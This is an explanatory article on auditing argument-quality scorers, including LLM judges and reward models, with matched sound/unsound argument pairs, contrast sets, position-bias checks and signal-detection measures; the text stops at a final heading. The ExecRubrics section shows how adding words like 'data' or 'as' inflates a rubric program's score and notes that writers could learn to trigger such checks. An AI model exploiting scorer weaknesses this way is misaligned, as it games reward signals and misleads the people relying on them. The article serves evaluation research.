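# Testing argument quality scorers with matched pairs of sound and unsound arguments

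## What argument quality scorers measure and why soundness needs its own test

An argument quality scorer is any person, model or program that rates or ranks arguments. Researchers want such scores for argument search engines and for tools that help students write, and AI developers use closely related scores to train language models. A high score may reflect good reasoning or only good writing. One way to find out is to take a sound argument, make a small edit that breaks the reasoning without changing the length, tone or fluency, and see whether the score falls.

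Here are two versions of a case for text reminders at a clinic:

> The clinic should text patients the day before an appointment. In a trial that randomly assigned 2,000 patients, those who got texts missed fewer appointments, and each text costs less than a penny.

> The clinic should text patients the day before an appointment. In a trial that let 2,000 patients choose whether to get texts, those who got them missed fewer appointments, and each text costs less than a penny.

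In the first version, patients were chosen at random to get the texts, so the two groups were probably alike in other ways and the texts are the likely cause of the difference. In the second, the patients who asked for reminders may have been the organised ones, who would have turned up anyway. The two versions read equally well, so a score for writing should be the same for both, but a score for reasoning should be lower for the second.

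### Soundness and persuasiveness

In logic, an argument is sound if its form is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, and its premises are in fact true. Suppose that every patient who missed an appointment in March got a letter, and that Ms Ortiz missed one in March. It follows that she got a letter. If we knew instead that she got a letter, it wouldn't follow that she had missed an appointment, because the clinic also writes to people about other things.

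Few everyday arguments work like this. A well-run trial makes it reasonable to send reminders, but it does not make the conclusion certain, and a later trial could overturn it. In their survey of the field, *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017) explain that theorists usually judge such arguments by their cogency instead. A cogent argument has premises that are acceptable (its audience has good reason to believe them), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient to draw it. Theorists ask for acceptable premises rather than true ones because it is often unclear whether a premise is true. For testing scorers, an argument therefore counts as sound if its premises are true or acceptable, are relevant to the conclusion and give it enough support.

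Persuasiveness is how far an argument moves an audience towards its conclusion, whether or not the argument is sound. Persuasiveness and soundness overlap, since giving good reasons is one way to persuade. Aristotle listed two others, the speaker's credibility and the appeal to emotion. But a reader who has never thought about how trials work may find the two clinic arguments equally persuasive, even though only one is sound. Calling an argument "strong" blurs the difference between persuasiveness and soundness. Wachsmuth and colleagues quote Chaïm Perelman and a co-author, who asked in a 1969 work whether a strong argument is one that persuades its audience or one that ought to.

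### The parts of argument quality

From the theories they surveyed, Wachsmuth and colleagues built a taxonomy of 15 dimensions that much later work has adopted. It has three main branches, plus a rating for overall quality:

- **Logical quality** is cogency, made up of the acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises.
- **Rhetorical quality** is effectiveness in persuading an audience. It covers credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate language and the order in which the points come.
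- **Dialectical quality** is reasonableness, or how well an argument helps to settle a disagreement. It depends on whether the whole audience could accept the argument, whether it moves the discussion forward, and whether it answers the objections that people are likely to raise.

Soundness belongs to the logical branch, and an argument can be unsound in more than one way. Each edit below makes the first clinic argument unsound at a different point.

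| Edit | What goes wrong | Part of logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| The text keeps "less than a penny", but the clinic really pays 40 pence | A premise is false | Acceptability |
| "Missed fewer appointments" becomes "liked the wording" | The premise may be true but has no bearing on attendance | Relevance |
| "Assigned by lot" becomes "left to choose" | The premise is relevant but leaves another explanation open | Sufficiency |

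The parts are not fully independent, because premises must be relevant to be sufficient. The second edit therefore also weakens the argument's support, while the third does not affect relevance. Many such flaws are named fallacies, which are recognised patterns of reasoning whose premises do not give the support they appear to. None of the three edits changes clarity, tone or order much, so a scorer that responds only to those qualities would give all the versions about the same mark.

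### Four kinds of scorer

Human raters are the oldest kind of scorer in this research. Researchers often hire crowd raters, who are paid online workers without special training in argument, because experts are slow and expensive. The second kind of scorer is a model trained on crowd ratings to predict how the crowd would rate new arguments.

A language model judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or choose the better of two, so it needs no such training. A reward model, by contrast, learns to score answers numerically, usually from many pairs in which somebody has marked the answer they preferred. Developers then train another model to produce answers that score highly. If the reward model doesn't give lower scores for bad reasoning, this training won't discourage it.

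All four involve human preference. Crowd raters express it directly, trained scorers and reward models learn it from labels, and researchers commonly check language model judges by comparing their verdicts with people's. So the question those people were asked matters a good deal.

### What the IBM annotators answered

Two widely used datasets come from IBM Research, which was building a service that gathers short arguments from the public and turns the best of them into a speech or narrative. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (Toledo, Gretz and colleagues, 2019) describes one of them, a set of about 6,300 arguments of 8 to 36 words that contributors wrote on subjects such as flu vaccination, gambling and violent video games. Annotators saw each argument alone and answered yes or no to whether, leaving their own opinion aside, they would recommend that a friend preparing a speech use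 it as it stood. Each argument's score was the share of yes answers.

Annotators also saw 14,000 pairs in which both arguments took the same side of the issue, and had to say which one "would have been preferred by most people". This required them to guess at popular taste rather than give their own judgement. Neither this question nor the earlier one mentions truth or support.

One published pair concerns a ban on selling violent games to minors. Every annotator preferred the argument that children copy the media they consume and so will become more violent without a ban. The other argument was a muddled complaint that such games are less fun and "exclude softer souls". The preferred argument is clearer and more to the point, but its soundness depends on whether violent games make children violent, which nobody asked the annotators to check.

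Toledo and colleagues paired only arguments whose lengths differed by 20% or less, to limit the use of length as a shortcut for judging quality. They also found that annotators agreed more on pairs than on single arguments, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.42 versus 0.1 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

*A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (Gretz, Friedman and colleagues, 2019) presents the larger dataset, in which ten annotators answered the same speech question about each of 30,497 arguments on 71 topics. One of its two scoring methods takes the share of yes votes, giving more weight to annotators who tend to agree with the others. This sensibly reduces the effect of careless answers, but it would also give less weight to an annotator who regularly caught flaws that everyone else missed.

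Gretz and colleagues then trained scorers on these labels, the best of them built on BERT, a language model from 2018. Training minimised the squared difference between the model's output and the crowd's score. Write *x* for an argument, *y* for its crowd score and *f*(*x*) for the model's output. The function that makes the average of (*f*(*x*) − *y*)² as small as possible is

*f*(*x*) = E[*y* | *x*],

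the average crowd score to expect for an argument like *x*. A perfect learner would therefore report how many annotators are likely to recommend the argument. If the crowd does not notice that patients chose their own group in the second clinic trial, the perfect learner gives both versions the same score, and by the standard of its training it has made no mistake. The real model was well short of perfect. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the crowd's, against 0.21 for a baseline that looked only at length.

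Three experienced annotators rated 100 of the arguments on ten dimensions from the taxonomy, using a three-point scale and without seeing the crowd's scores. The top fifth of arguments by crowd score differed from the bottom fifth most in their contribution to settling the issue (a gap of 0.72 points) and in effectiveness (0.64). So the crowd's scores do track real differences between the arguments, but the widest gaps are outside the taxonomy's logical branch. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 83 papers, describes this line of work as treating quality as a preference relation, which seems right.

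Researchers have since used these labels to test newer systems. Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) collected 46 argumentation tasks in *ArgBench*, including a ranking task from the larger IBM dataset, and tested 11 language models on them. They concluded that judging argument quality was the hardest skill for the models. GPT-4.1 did best at it, with an average F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.477. A low score on the IBM task could mean that a model misjudged the reasoning, or that it judged the reasoning well but the crowd that supplied the labels did not.

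### Why agreement with people is weak evidence

Researchers usually validate a scorer by checking how closely its ratings match human ones. This does not work well for soundness, partly because different faults tend to occur together in ordinary arguments. One entry in the larger IBM dataset, which scored 0.05 out of 1, reads in full, "we should subsidize student loans for reach excelent education". The argument does little more than repeat the motion it is meant to support, and its grammar and spelling are poor. We cannot tell which of these faults the annotators marked down.

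The expert ratings suggest that the crowd's scores generally mix the quality of the writing with the quality of the reasoning. The average expert rating rose with the crowd's score on all ten dimensions, including clarity and the acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises. Suppose that in 100 pairs of ordinary arguments, each with one sound member, the sound argument is also the better written in 80. A scorer that responds only to style will pick the sound argument 80 times, so it will look as good as a scorer that examines the reasoning and gets 20 pairs wrong.

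The human ratings may also share the scorer's fault. If crowd raters overlook a flaw, a scorer that detects it will be marked down for differing from their ratings. Experiments are needed to show how often ordinary raters overlook flaws, but what the labels measure is already a reason for caution. Wachsmuth and colleagues said that the "convincingness" labels in an earlier crowd dataset really reflected rhetorical effectiveness.

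Replacing the crowd with experts helps less than one might hope, because experts also disagree. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues, 2024) measured agreement among three experts in computational argumentation who applied the full taxonomy to the same arguments. Their Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.40 overall and 0.27 on the sufficiency of the premises, which is where the second clinic argument fails.

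*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) shows how hard it is to infer soundness from an agreement figure. In the study, 12 open-weight models judged 13,952 pairs drawn from 1,271 debate portal arguments on 20 topics. For each pair, a model chose the logically stronger argument or declared a tie, then did the same for rhetorical and dialectical strength. The human labels for each pair came from a single crowdworker.

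To turn the pairwise choices into a ranking, the study used the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies the training of many reward models. It gives each argument *i* a strength γᵢ, and the probability that *i* beats *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ).

An argument of strength 3 should beat one of strength 1 three times out of four. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that best fit all the choices, and sorting by strength gives the ranking.

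The best performer was Meta's Llama-70B with three worked examples in its prompt. Averaged over the three kinds of quality, its rankings correlated moderately with the human ones (Spearman 0.477, Kendall 0.327). Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for its individual choices, but their kappa values should be read with caution. Under the standard formula, a judge that always gives the same answer gets a kappa of exactly zero, yet on logic they report 0.442 for always choosing argument A and 0.288 for random guessing. The raw percentages are a safer guide. On logical quality, Llama-70B gave the same answer as the crowdworker 53.0% of the time, compared with 48.3% for always choosing A and 35.6% for guessing.

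The results differed little across the three kinds of quality, with a Spearman correlation of 0.479 for logic, 0.488 for rhetoric and 0.464 for dialectic. The model may be equally good at judging all three. Or the model and the crowdworkers may each have formed one general impression of each argument, in which case all three correlations measure how well those impressions match. Ocampo and colleagues warn that a model might rate logic by how confidently an argument is phrased, and their prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other dimensions. Today's stronger models might well match the crowd more closely on the same data, but that would not show which explanation is right.

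### Debaters who persuade and debaters who win

Soundness needs its own test mainly because persuasive arguments are not always logical. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tried to measure persuasiveness and logic separately for the same debaters. They staged 192 debates on the role of the British government in health care, immigration and welfare. The debaters were 13 computer science students and three language models, each of which was tested in three set-ups. Each model debated alone, as several cooperating agents, and as cooperating agents supplied with material from a knowledge base.

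For the subjective ranking, crowdworkers compared four-turn excerpts from different debates and said which speaker had the more persuasive arguments, making 9,702 judgements in all. The logical ranking came from the outcomes of the debates. Formal rules let a speaker make a claim, ask why, give a reason, question, concede or retract. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or by retracting their own.

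The language models took the top nine places in the crowd's subjective ranking. A student whom the crowd had ranked 15th came first in the logical ranking, and students held five of its top ten places. The crowd's two favourites, the most elaborate versions of GPT-4o and Grok-3, fell from first and second to 13th and 14th. About 38% of pairs of debaters swapped order between the two rankings.

The study's design does not show that the models argued fluently but unsoundly. Losing depended on conceding or retracting, and the language models judged for themselves whether they had done so. A debater with a bad case could avoid losing by refusing to concede, and a false premise did no harm if the opponent did not challenge it. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that some models may be readier to concede than others. They also used a single topic and ran no significance tests. The study is decent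 evidence that crowd preference can differ from another reasonable measure of arguing well. It does not show how the crowd would have scored the same speech with one premise made false, because the excerpts came from different speakers and differed in both wording and content.

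## How a matched pair is built and how a scorer is graded on it

In the debates that Robinson and colleagues staged, either the wording or the content of the excerpts could have swayed the crowd. A matched pair, like the two clinic arguments, avoids this problem because its sound and unsound versions differ only by a small edit. If a scorer reliably prefers the sound versions, something about the edits must be responsible, so the designer must make them change the reasoning and as little else as possible.

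### Contrast sets

Linguists have long used matched pairs. To show that English treats "b" and "p" as different sounds, they point to "bat" and "pat", which differ only in that sound and mean different things. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea into a general method for testing language models.

Matched pairs are meant to fix a problem with ordinary test sets, which often have gaps that make guessing easy. In one popular dataset, models must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in the examples where it does follow. A model that learns this can do well without understanding the sentences, because the test examples have the same gap as the training examples.

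Gardner and colleagues asked experts to make small changes to existing test items, most of which change the correct answer. One item pairs the claim that pupils should wear school uniforms with the remark that uniforms emphasise the social divisions they are supposed to eliminate. The remark counts against that claim, but it supports the changed claim that schools should ban uniforms. A model that has only learned to link talk of social divisions with the answer "against" will get the second version wrong.

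The formal definition uses a distance *d* between texts. Write *x* for the original item, *x*′ for a text near it and *y*′ for the correct label of *x*′. The local decision boundary around *x* is the set

{(*x*′, *y*′) : *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε},

which contains every text within a small distance ε of the original, together with its correct label. A contrast set is any sample from this neighbourhood. No formula captures how close two arguments are in the sense that matters here, so Gardner and colleagues left the distance to expert judgement.

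They graded models by consistency, which requires a correct answer on every item in a set, including the original. This is much stricter than ordinary accuracy. Suppose each set has one sound and one unsound argument. A model that calls everything sound gets half the texts right, but its consistency is zero. Tossing a coin for each text gives a consistency of 25% on average.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models they tested did worse on the edited items in all ten. On a reading test that requires arithmetic, a model's score fell from 79.9 to 54.2, and its consistency, the share of sets in which it got every item right, was only 39.0%. On the dataset with the uniforms example, the score fell just 4.6 points and consistency was 78.8%. Among the tasks with two possible answers, the lowest consistency was 17.3%, from a grammar program that had to decide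 what a phrase attaches to, as in "We ate spaghetti with forks" and "We ate spaghetti with meatballs". That is below the 25% expected from coin flips, because the program nearly always kept the same attachment when the meaning changed. Today's models would do far better on these tasks, but the grammar result shows that a respectable accuracy score can conceal a fixed habit.

The models might have scored lower on the edited items because those items were harder. To check, the researchers took the test themselves on four of the datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. On the uniforms dataset they scored 91.5 on the originals and 90.3 on the edited versions, so difficulty explains little of the models' drop there.

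Contrast sets are nearly the reverse of adversarial examples, though the two are easy to confuse. An adversarial example changes a text so that a model's answer changes although the correct answer does not, as when somebody swaps synonyms in a film review until a classifier calls a positive review negative. The edits in a contrast set usually do change the correct answer, and the test is whether the model's answer changes with it. Gardner and colleagues also advise against choosing edits by watching a model fail, since the set would then reflect that model's quirks.

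A failure on a contrast set is stronger evidence than a pass. If a scorer gives a broken argument the same mark as the sound one, it has missed that flaw. If it gives a lower mark, it may have detected the flaw, or it may have responded to a word introduced by the edit. The set also can't include every text close to the original, so the scorer might still fail on versions left out. Gardner and colleagues describe this limitation by saying that contrast sets have only negative predictive power.

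### Building a pair about bike lanes

Here is a short sound argument:

> Injuries fell on streets given protected bike lanes and stayed level on matched streets without them, so the lanes probably cut injuries.

The matched streets had similar traffic and injury counts beforehand. If mild weather or a fall in driving had made the whole city safer, injuries should have fallen on those streets too. They didn't, so the lanes are the likely cause. Because the conclusion includes the word "probably", it doesn't go beyond the evidence.

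To break the argument, we need to find the part that the conclusion depends on, which is the comparison, and change it without disturbing the rest:

> Injuries fell on streets given protected bike lanes and fell equally on matched streets without them, so the lanes probably cut injuries.

This is a soundness-breaking edit because the evidence now suggests that the lanes made no difference, but the conclusion and its confident wording are unchanged. "Stayed level" and "fell equally" are both two words and 12 characters long, counting the space.

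Other edits to the same sentence test other things. Suppose city records confirm the original claim that injuries on the matched streets stayed level.

| Version | Edit to the sound argument | What it tests | Surface features it disturbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken comparison | "stayed level" becomes "fell equally" | Whether the scorer notices that the evidence no longer supports the conclusion | The verb "fell" now occurs twice |
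| Missing comparison | Cut "and stayed level on matched streets without them" | Whether it notices that needed support is absent | The text shrinks from 22 words to 14 and has less detail |
| False fact | "stayed level" becomes "rose" | Whether it checks premises against the records | The text is one word shorter |
| Neutral | "stayed level" becomes "held steady" | Whether it reacts to a change of wording alone | Hardly any |

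The last row is a soundness-neutral edit, which is similar in size but leaves the reasoning intact. A good scorer should give this version about the same mark as the original.

The false-fact version is a fair test only if the scorer can find out what happened. It reads as a slightly better argument than the original, because in it injuries moved in opposite directions on the two groups of streets, so a scorer without the records has no reason to mark it down. But supplying the records would make the broken-comparison pair a poor test of reasoning. "Fell equally" also contradicts them, so a scorer could reject that version for its false premise without noticing the bad reasoning. A designer should therefore withhold the records to test reasoning and supply them to test fact-checking.

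The missing comparison is a milder flaw than the broken one, because it leaves open whether the lanes worked, whereas an equal fall elsewhere is evidence that they didn't. A good scorer should therefore take off fewer marks for it. But leaving out the comparison also shortens the text, and a scorer that gives higher marks to longer texts would mark it down for that too. The designer can replace the missing words with eight that add no support, such as "where crews finished the work ahead of schedule", though a scorer might mark down the padded version just for including an irrelevant detail. Using both the short and the padded version helps, because length can't explain a lower score for the padded one.

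A scorer might mark down the version with the broken comparison just because it repeats "fell". The "held steady" version can't rule this out, because it repeats nothing. Another version could use "barely fell", which repeats the verb but keeps most of the difference between the two groups of streets. If the score drops for "fell equally" but not for "barely fell", repetition is probably not the reason.

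If the designer makes every pair by editing a sound argument into an unsound one, a scorer could spot the unsound versions by small signs of editing. Starting half of the pairs from an unsound argument and repairing it removes this clue.

### Checking the pairs

The person who wrote an edit is a poor judge of whether it worked. Several other people should label each text as sound or unsound without knowing which version came first, and ideally each person should see only one version from a pair. They are likely to disagree, since the three experts in Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' study agreed only weakly on whether premises were sufficient. Throwing out every disputed pair would tend to leave the pairs with the most obvious flaws, which make scorers look better than they are. Reporting results for the disputed pairs separately is more informative.

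Length is simple to control, as Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) did in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* when they tested judges on pairs of good and bad answers. They accepted a pair only if the two answers differed by at most 20 words and 25% in length, then chose the most closely matched pairs. Controlling tone requires human ratings. People who don't know the test's purpose can rate how fluent and how confident each text sounds, and the average ratings should be about equal for the sound and unsound versions.

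A third check is to train a simple classifier to tell the versions apart by style alone. If the pairs are clean, it should be right about half the time. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this check in *Personalized RewardBench* on 2,830 pairs of answers that test whether reward models can recognise what a particular user wants. In each pair, a language model had written one answer to meet the user's needs and the other to avoid meeting them.

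Ma and colleagues trained two classifiers on 80% of the users and tested them on the rest. One used only how often each answer contained 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". The other used the number of words and sentences, average sentence length, variety of vocabulary and density of punctuation. Across three topic areas, the classifiers were right 61% to 65% of the time.

Ma and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably identify the preferred answer from style. That is fair, but the classifiers would score 50% if style held no clues, and they score higher, so style does reveal something. In every topic area, both classifiers beat the weakest off-the-shelf reward model in the study, which scored between 48.5% and 59.0%. The classifiers had an advantage in this comparison because they had trained on other pairs from the same benchmark.

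A stylistic clue can exist without any scorer using it. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of judges that look for mistakes in the records of AI agents, recommends moving the clue while leaving the mistake where it is. Any change in the verdict must then come from the clue. Ma and colleagues similarly had a language model paraphrase every answer. The accuracy of six reward models shifted by at most 2.1 percentage points, which suggests the models weren't relying on particular phrases. They may still have relied on features that survive paraphrasing, such as the order of points or the amount of detail.

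Even if a classifier scores only 50%, the pairs may not be clean. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed that a model which sees only part of each example can miss trivial patterns that are visible in the whole. For example, the sound and unsound versions of the bike lane pair contain exactly the same function words, so Ma and colleagues' first classifier could not tell them apart, but a scorer that reads the full text can see the repeated "fell". A set of 200 pairs should therefore not use "fell equally" 200 times, because a scorer could learn the phrase instead of the flaw.

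### A scoring program that counts words

The value of a matched pair is easiest to see with a scorer whose workings are public. In *ExecRubrics*, Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026) had language models translate written marking criteria into Python programs, which run faster than language model judges and can be inspected. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a program that scores arguments on 14 criteria from the taxonomy of Wachsmuth and colleagues, each worth up to 10 points. The published code covers cogency, the acceptability of the premises and "global sufficiency", or how well the argument deals with objections.

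The program looks for listed words and phrases. "Because", "evidence" and "data" are signs of a premise, "therefore" and "so" are signs of a conclusion, and "however" is a sign that the writer has considered an objection. Suppose that it has to score the sound bike lane argument as an answer to "Should the city build protected bike lanes?" The code awards points as follows:

- **Cogency:** "So" earns 2 points for a conclusion and 1 for a logical link. Sharing words with the question earns another 1. The program takes off 1.5 because it finds no premise words.
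- **Acceptability:** The argument earns 1 point for avoiding words like "always" and 1 for containing no insults. "Probably" earns nothing, because the list of cautious words includes "likely" and "plausibly" but not "probably".
- **Global sufficiency:** The conclusion earns 1.5 points, and the program takes off 1 because the text has fewer than 35 words.

The sound, unsound and neutral versions all get the same points, because "stayed level", "fell equally" and "held steady" are on none of the program's lists and each version has 22 words. The program is meant for longer arguments, but lengthening every version equally would not help it tell them apart, since the published code never compares what happened on the two groups of streets.

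We can also easily make the unsound version score higher than the sound one. If we start it with "City data show that", the program counts "data" as both a premise and evidence, which adds 3.5 points for cogency and 1.5 for acceptability, although the reasoning is no better. Some words earn points by accident, because the program counts "as" as a premise word and looks for it even inside other words. Changing "rose" to "increased", which contains "as", would add 2.5 points for cogency to the false-fact version.

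Yet on 94 ordinary pairs of arguments, this program picked the preferred one 81% of the time. A language model judge given the written criteria scored 76%, and GPT-5.5, judging the arguments directly, scored 90%. Good arguments tend to contain words like "because" and "evidence", so counting these words works quite well unless someone changes the reasoning but keeps the words. Dhole and colleagues themselves warn that a writer could learn to trigger the checks without meeting the criteria behind them.

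### Wins, ties and losses

The basic measure for a set of matched pairs is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the sound version gets the higher score. In a hypothetical audit of 200 pairs, the sound version scores higher in 118, the two versions tie in 40, and the unsound version scores higher in 42. The accuracy depends a good deal on how we treat the ties.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
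|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy, with ties as failures | 118 / 200 | 59% |
| Accuracy with half a point for a tie | (118 + 20) / 200 | 69% |
| Accuracy with ties left out | 118 / 160 | 74% |
| Flaws that cost the argument nothing | (40 + 42) / 200 | 41% |

We can also ask whether the scorer prefers sound arguments at all. Leave out the ties and write *W* for the wins and *L* for the losses. If the scorer had no preference, *W* − *L* would be zero on average, with a standard deviation of √(*W* + *L*). The observed difference, measured in standard deviations, is

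*z* = (*W* − *L*) / √(*W* + *L*) = 76 / √160 ≈ 6.0.

Chance would almost never produce a value this large, so the preference for sound versions is real. But the scorer still failed to penalise 41% of the flaws, or between 34% and 48% allowing for sampling error. A large *z* shows only that the preference exists. With 800 pairs and the same proportions, *z* would double to 12, but the scorer would still fail to penalise 41% of the flaws.

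Ties can arise because the scale is too coarse. A judge that gives whole marks from 1 to 5 may respond to a flaw too weakly to change the mark. The designer can check for this by using a finer scale or averaging several runs. But a student whose flawed essay gets the same mark as a sound one learns nothing about the flaw, so counting ties as failures is the sensible default. Usami and colleagues also count them this way when they measure how often a judge finds the better answer.

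The size of the drop matters too. Studies of automatic paper reviewers divide the average drop by the spread of the scores so that they can compare reviewers with different scales. Reporting each type of edit separately also helps, because a single average can hide a weakness on one type. Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling edits by type from the start. On the reading test with arithmetic, their model scored 67.5 on questions with an added reasoning step but 47.3 on those that changed the order of events.

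When an audit includes several versions of each argument, we can also apply the consistency measure. To be consistent on the bike lane argument, a scorer would have to mark the sound version above the versions with a broken or missing comparison, and give the neutral version about the same mark as the sound one. Versions of one argument are not independent evidence, so we learn less about a scorer from ten edits to the bike lane sentence than from one edit to each of ten arguments.

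### Swapping the order

Some scorers read both versions together and choose the better one, so they may favour a text because of its position. A scorer that always picks the first text would get 100% if the sound version always came first. To prevent this, the tester presents each pair twice, in opposite orders, and gives credit only when the scorer picks the sound version both times.

Matched pairs need this precaution more than most because position matters most when the two texts are close in quality, according to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and found that small models often gave inconsistent verdicts. The rates were 25% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 76% for Llama 3 8B.

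Larger models usually have less position bias, but not always. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and measured how far the first text's share of wins departed from one half. This ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, which gave about 69% of its verdicts to one position. Repeating the same question would not have exposed the bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts when asked again, yet both had a position bias above 0.1. Norman and colleagues found hardly any preference for longer answers in any of the judges, so length may matter less than it did for older models.

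Randomising the order makes the average fair but doesn't show why a judge made a particular choice. Running each pair in both orders lets us separate the pairs in which the same text won twice from those in which the same position won twice. Usami and colleagues did this with 60 pairs of answers that were worded differently but met the same requirements, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.1 8B never gave a tie. It chose the same position both times in 58 pairs and the same text both times in the other two, so nearly all of its apparent preferences were about position.

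The order of the two texts doesn't matter for reward models and other scorers that mark each text separately. If a scorer compares both texts at once and is run in both orders, its two verdicts count as one pair in the statistics.

### Subtracting the effect of neutral edits

Scores sometimes change when the reasoning hasn't, because the scorer may be noisy or may rate the original wording higher than any replacement. Soundness-neutral edits measure how often the score falls for such reasons. In the invented audit, the score fell after 59% of the soundness-breaking edits. Suppose it also fell after 23% of neutral edits to the same arguments. The difference, 36 percentage points, is a better estimate than the 59% of how much the scorer responds to the flaws themselves.

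For average scores the calculation is simpler still. Write *S*, *U* and *N* for the average scores of the sound, unsound and neutral versions. The drop from the flaw minus the drop from rewording is

(*S* − *U*) − (*S* − *N*) = *N* − *U*.

The original's score cancels out, leaving a comparison between two edited texts, one sound and one unsound. This is fairer than comparing an edited text with the original because both texts have been edited. It works only if the two kinds of edit change the style to the same degree. If the unsound versions all repeat a verb and the sound ones don't, the difference in scores still includes the effect of repetition. Some tests of reward models also vary style and correctness separately in a grid.

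Usami and colleagues tested the most extreme neutral edit, no edit at all, by giving judges two identical copies of an answer and counting how often they preferred one. They call such a preference "dark current", after the signal that a light sensor gives in the dark. Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical, non-blank answers, but on none of the 60 pairs with different wording. A judge can therefore pass the identical-copy test and still choose between equally good texts for no good reason.

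A judge can also pass a test that uses only identical copies by declaring too many ties. On 102 newly selected items, two Qwen models never preferred one identical copy to the other, whether the prompt was neutral or strict about when to declare a winner. That test alone would have given both prompts the same score. But when the two answers differed, the older model picked the better one 82% of the time with the neutral prompt and 59% with the strict one.

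### Judges that flag one text at a time

Many scorers read one argument at a time and either flag it as flawed or let it pass. Such a scorer can catch every flaw by flagging everything, so we need two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of unsound texts it flags, and the false positive rate *F* is the share of sound texts it flags. Researchers in signal detection call *F* the false alarm rate.

Suppose judge A flags 50% of unsound texts and 20% of sound ones, while judge B flags 80% and 60%. Judge B flags more of the unsound texts, but it also flags most of the sound ones. Signal detection theory gives separate measures of how well a judge distinguishes the two kinds of text and how readily it flags texts in general.

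The theory supposes that each text produces some level of suspicion in the judge, and that the judge flags the text when the suspicion passes a threshold. Unsound texts produce more suspicion on average, but the levels vary, so the two groups overlap. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*).

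Here *Z* turns a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that *Z*(0.5) = 0 and *Z*(0.8) ≈ 0.84. The position of the threshold is the criterion,

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

A positive *c* means the judge is biased against flagging, and a negative *c* means it is biased toward flagging. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the formulas for these and related tasks.

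| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 50% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 60% |
| *Z*(*H*) | 0.00 | 0.84 |
| *Z*(*F*) | −0.84 | 0.25 |
| *d*′ | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Criterion *c* | 0.42 | −0.55 |

Judge A is better at telling sound from unsound texts, even though it catches fewer flaws. If we lowered its threshold until it caught 80% of flaws, the theory predicts it would flag 50% of sound texts, compared with judge B's 60%. So someone who cares most about catching flaws is still better off choosing judge A and lowering its threshold, if the prompt or scale allows that.

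False positives matter even more outside the audit, where sound arguments may be much more common than unsound ones. If 100 of 1,000 arguments were unsound, judge A would flag 50 of those and 180 of the 900 sound ones. Judge B would flag 80 unsound arguments and 540 sound ones, so about seven in eight of its flags would be wrong.

We can also predict a judge's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it would pick the sound version if it saw both versions side by side and chose the less suspicious one. If the suspicion levels of the two texts varied independently, this accuracy would be Φ(*d*′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of *Z* and turns a point on the curve back into a proportion. That gives 72% for judge A and 66% for judge B. The versions in a matched pair share nearly all their words, so their suspicion levels probably rise and fall together, and the real accuracy could well be higher.

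The formulas break down if a judge flags every text in a group or none of them, because *Z* is then infinite. The usual fix, described in WISE's *Signal Detection* tutorial, is to replace a rate of 0 with 1/*N* and a rate of 1 with (*N* − 1)/*N*, where *N* is the number of texts in the group. The assumption of two equal normal curves is also an approximation. The theory can be applied to a language model without assuming that the model feels suspicion. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) applies it to question answering and treats it as a measure of performance, not a model of how language models think.

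An experiment with images shows why the criterion should be reported separately. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to judge answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. When a plausible explanation accompanied the answer, the models rejected fewer wrong answers (29.7% instead of 42.4%) but also fewer correct ones (12.6% instead of 23.3%). The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39, with no clear change in *d*′, and overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. If the experiment had included only wrong answers, the explanations would have seemed to make the judges worse at spotting errors.

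The opposite shift happens in people who learn to look out for deception. *Bad News* is an online game that trains players to recognise misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a reanalysis by Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, who found that in all but two cases the game made players more suspicious of headlines in general without making them better at telling true from false. Telling a language model judge to look hard for fallacies could have the same effect, which would look like an improvement in an audit that contains only unsound arguments. Matched pairs also include sound arguments, which are needed to tell the difference. The same pairs can be used as training data, known as counterfactual data, for classifiers that detect fallacies.

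## Human raters: fallacious moves, reasonable moves and degrees of evidence

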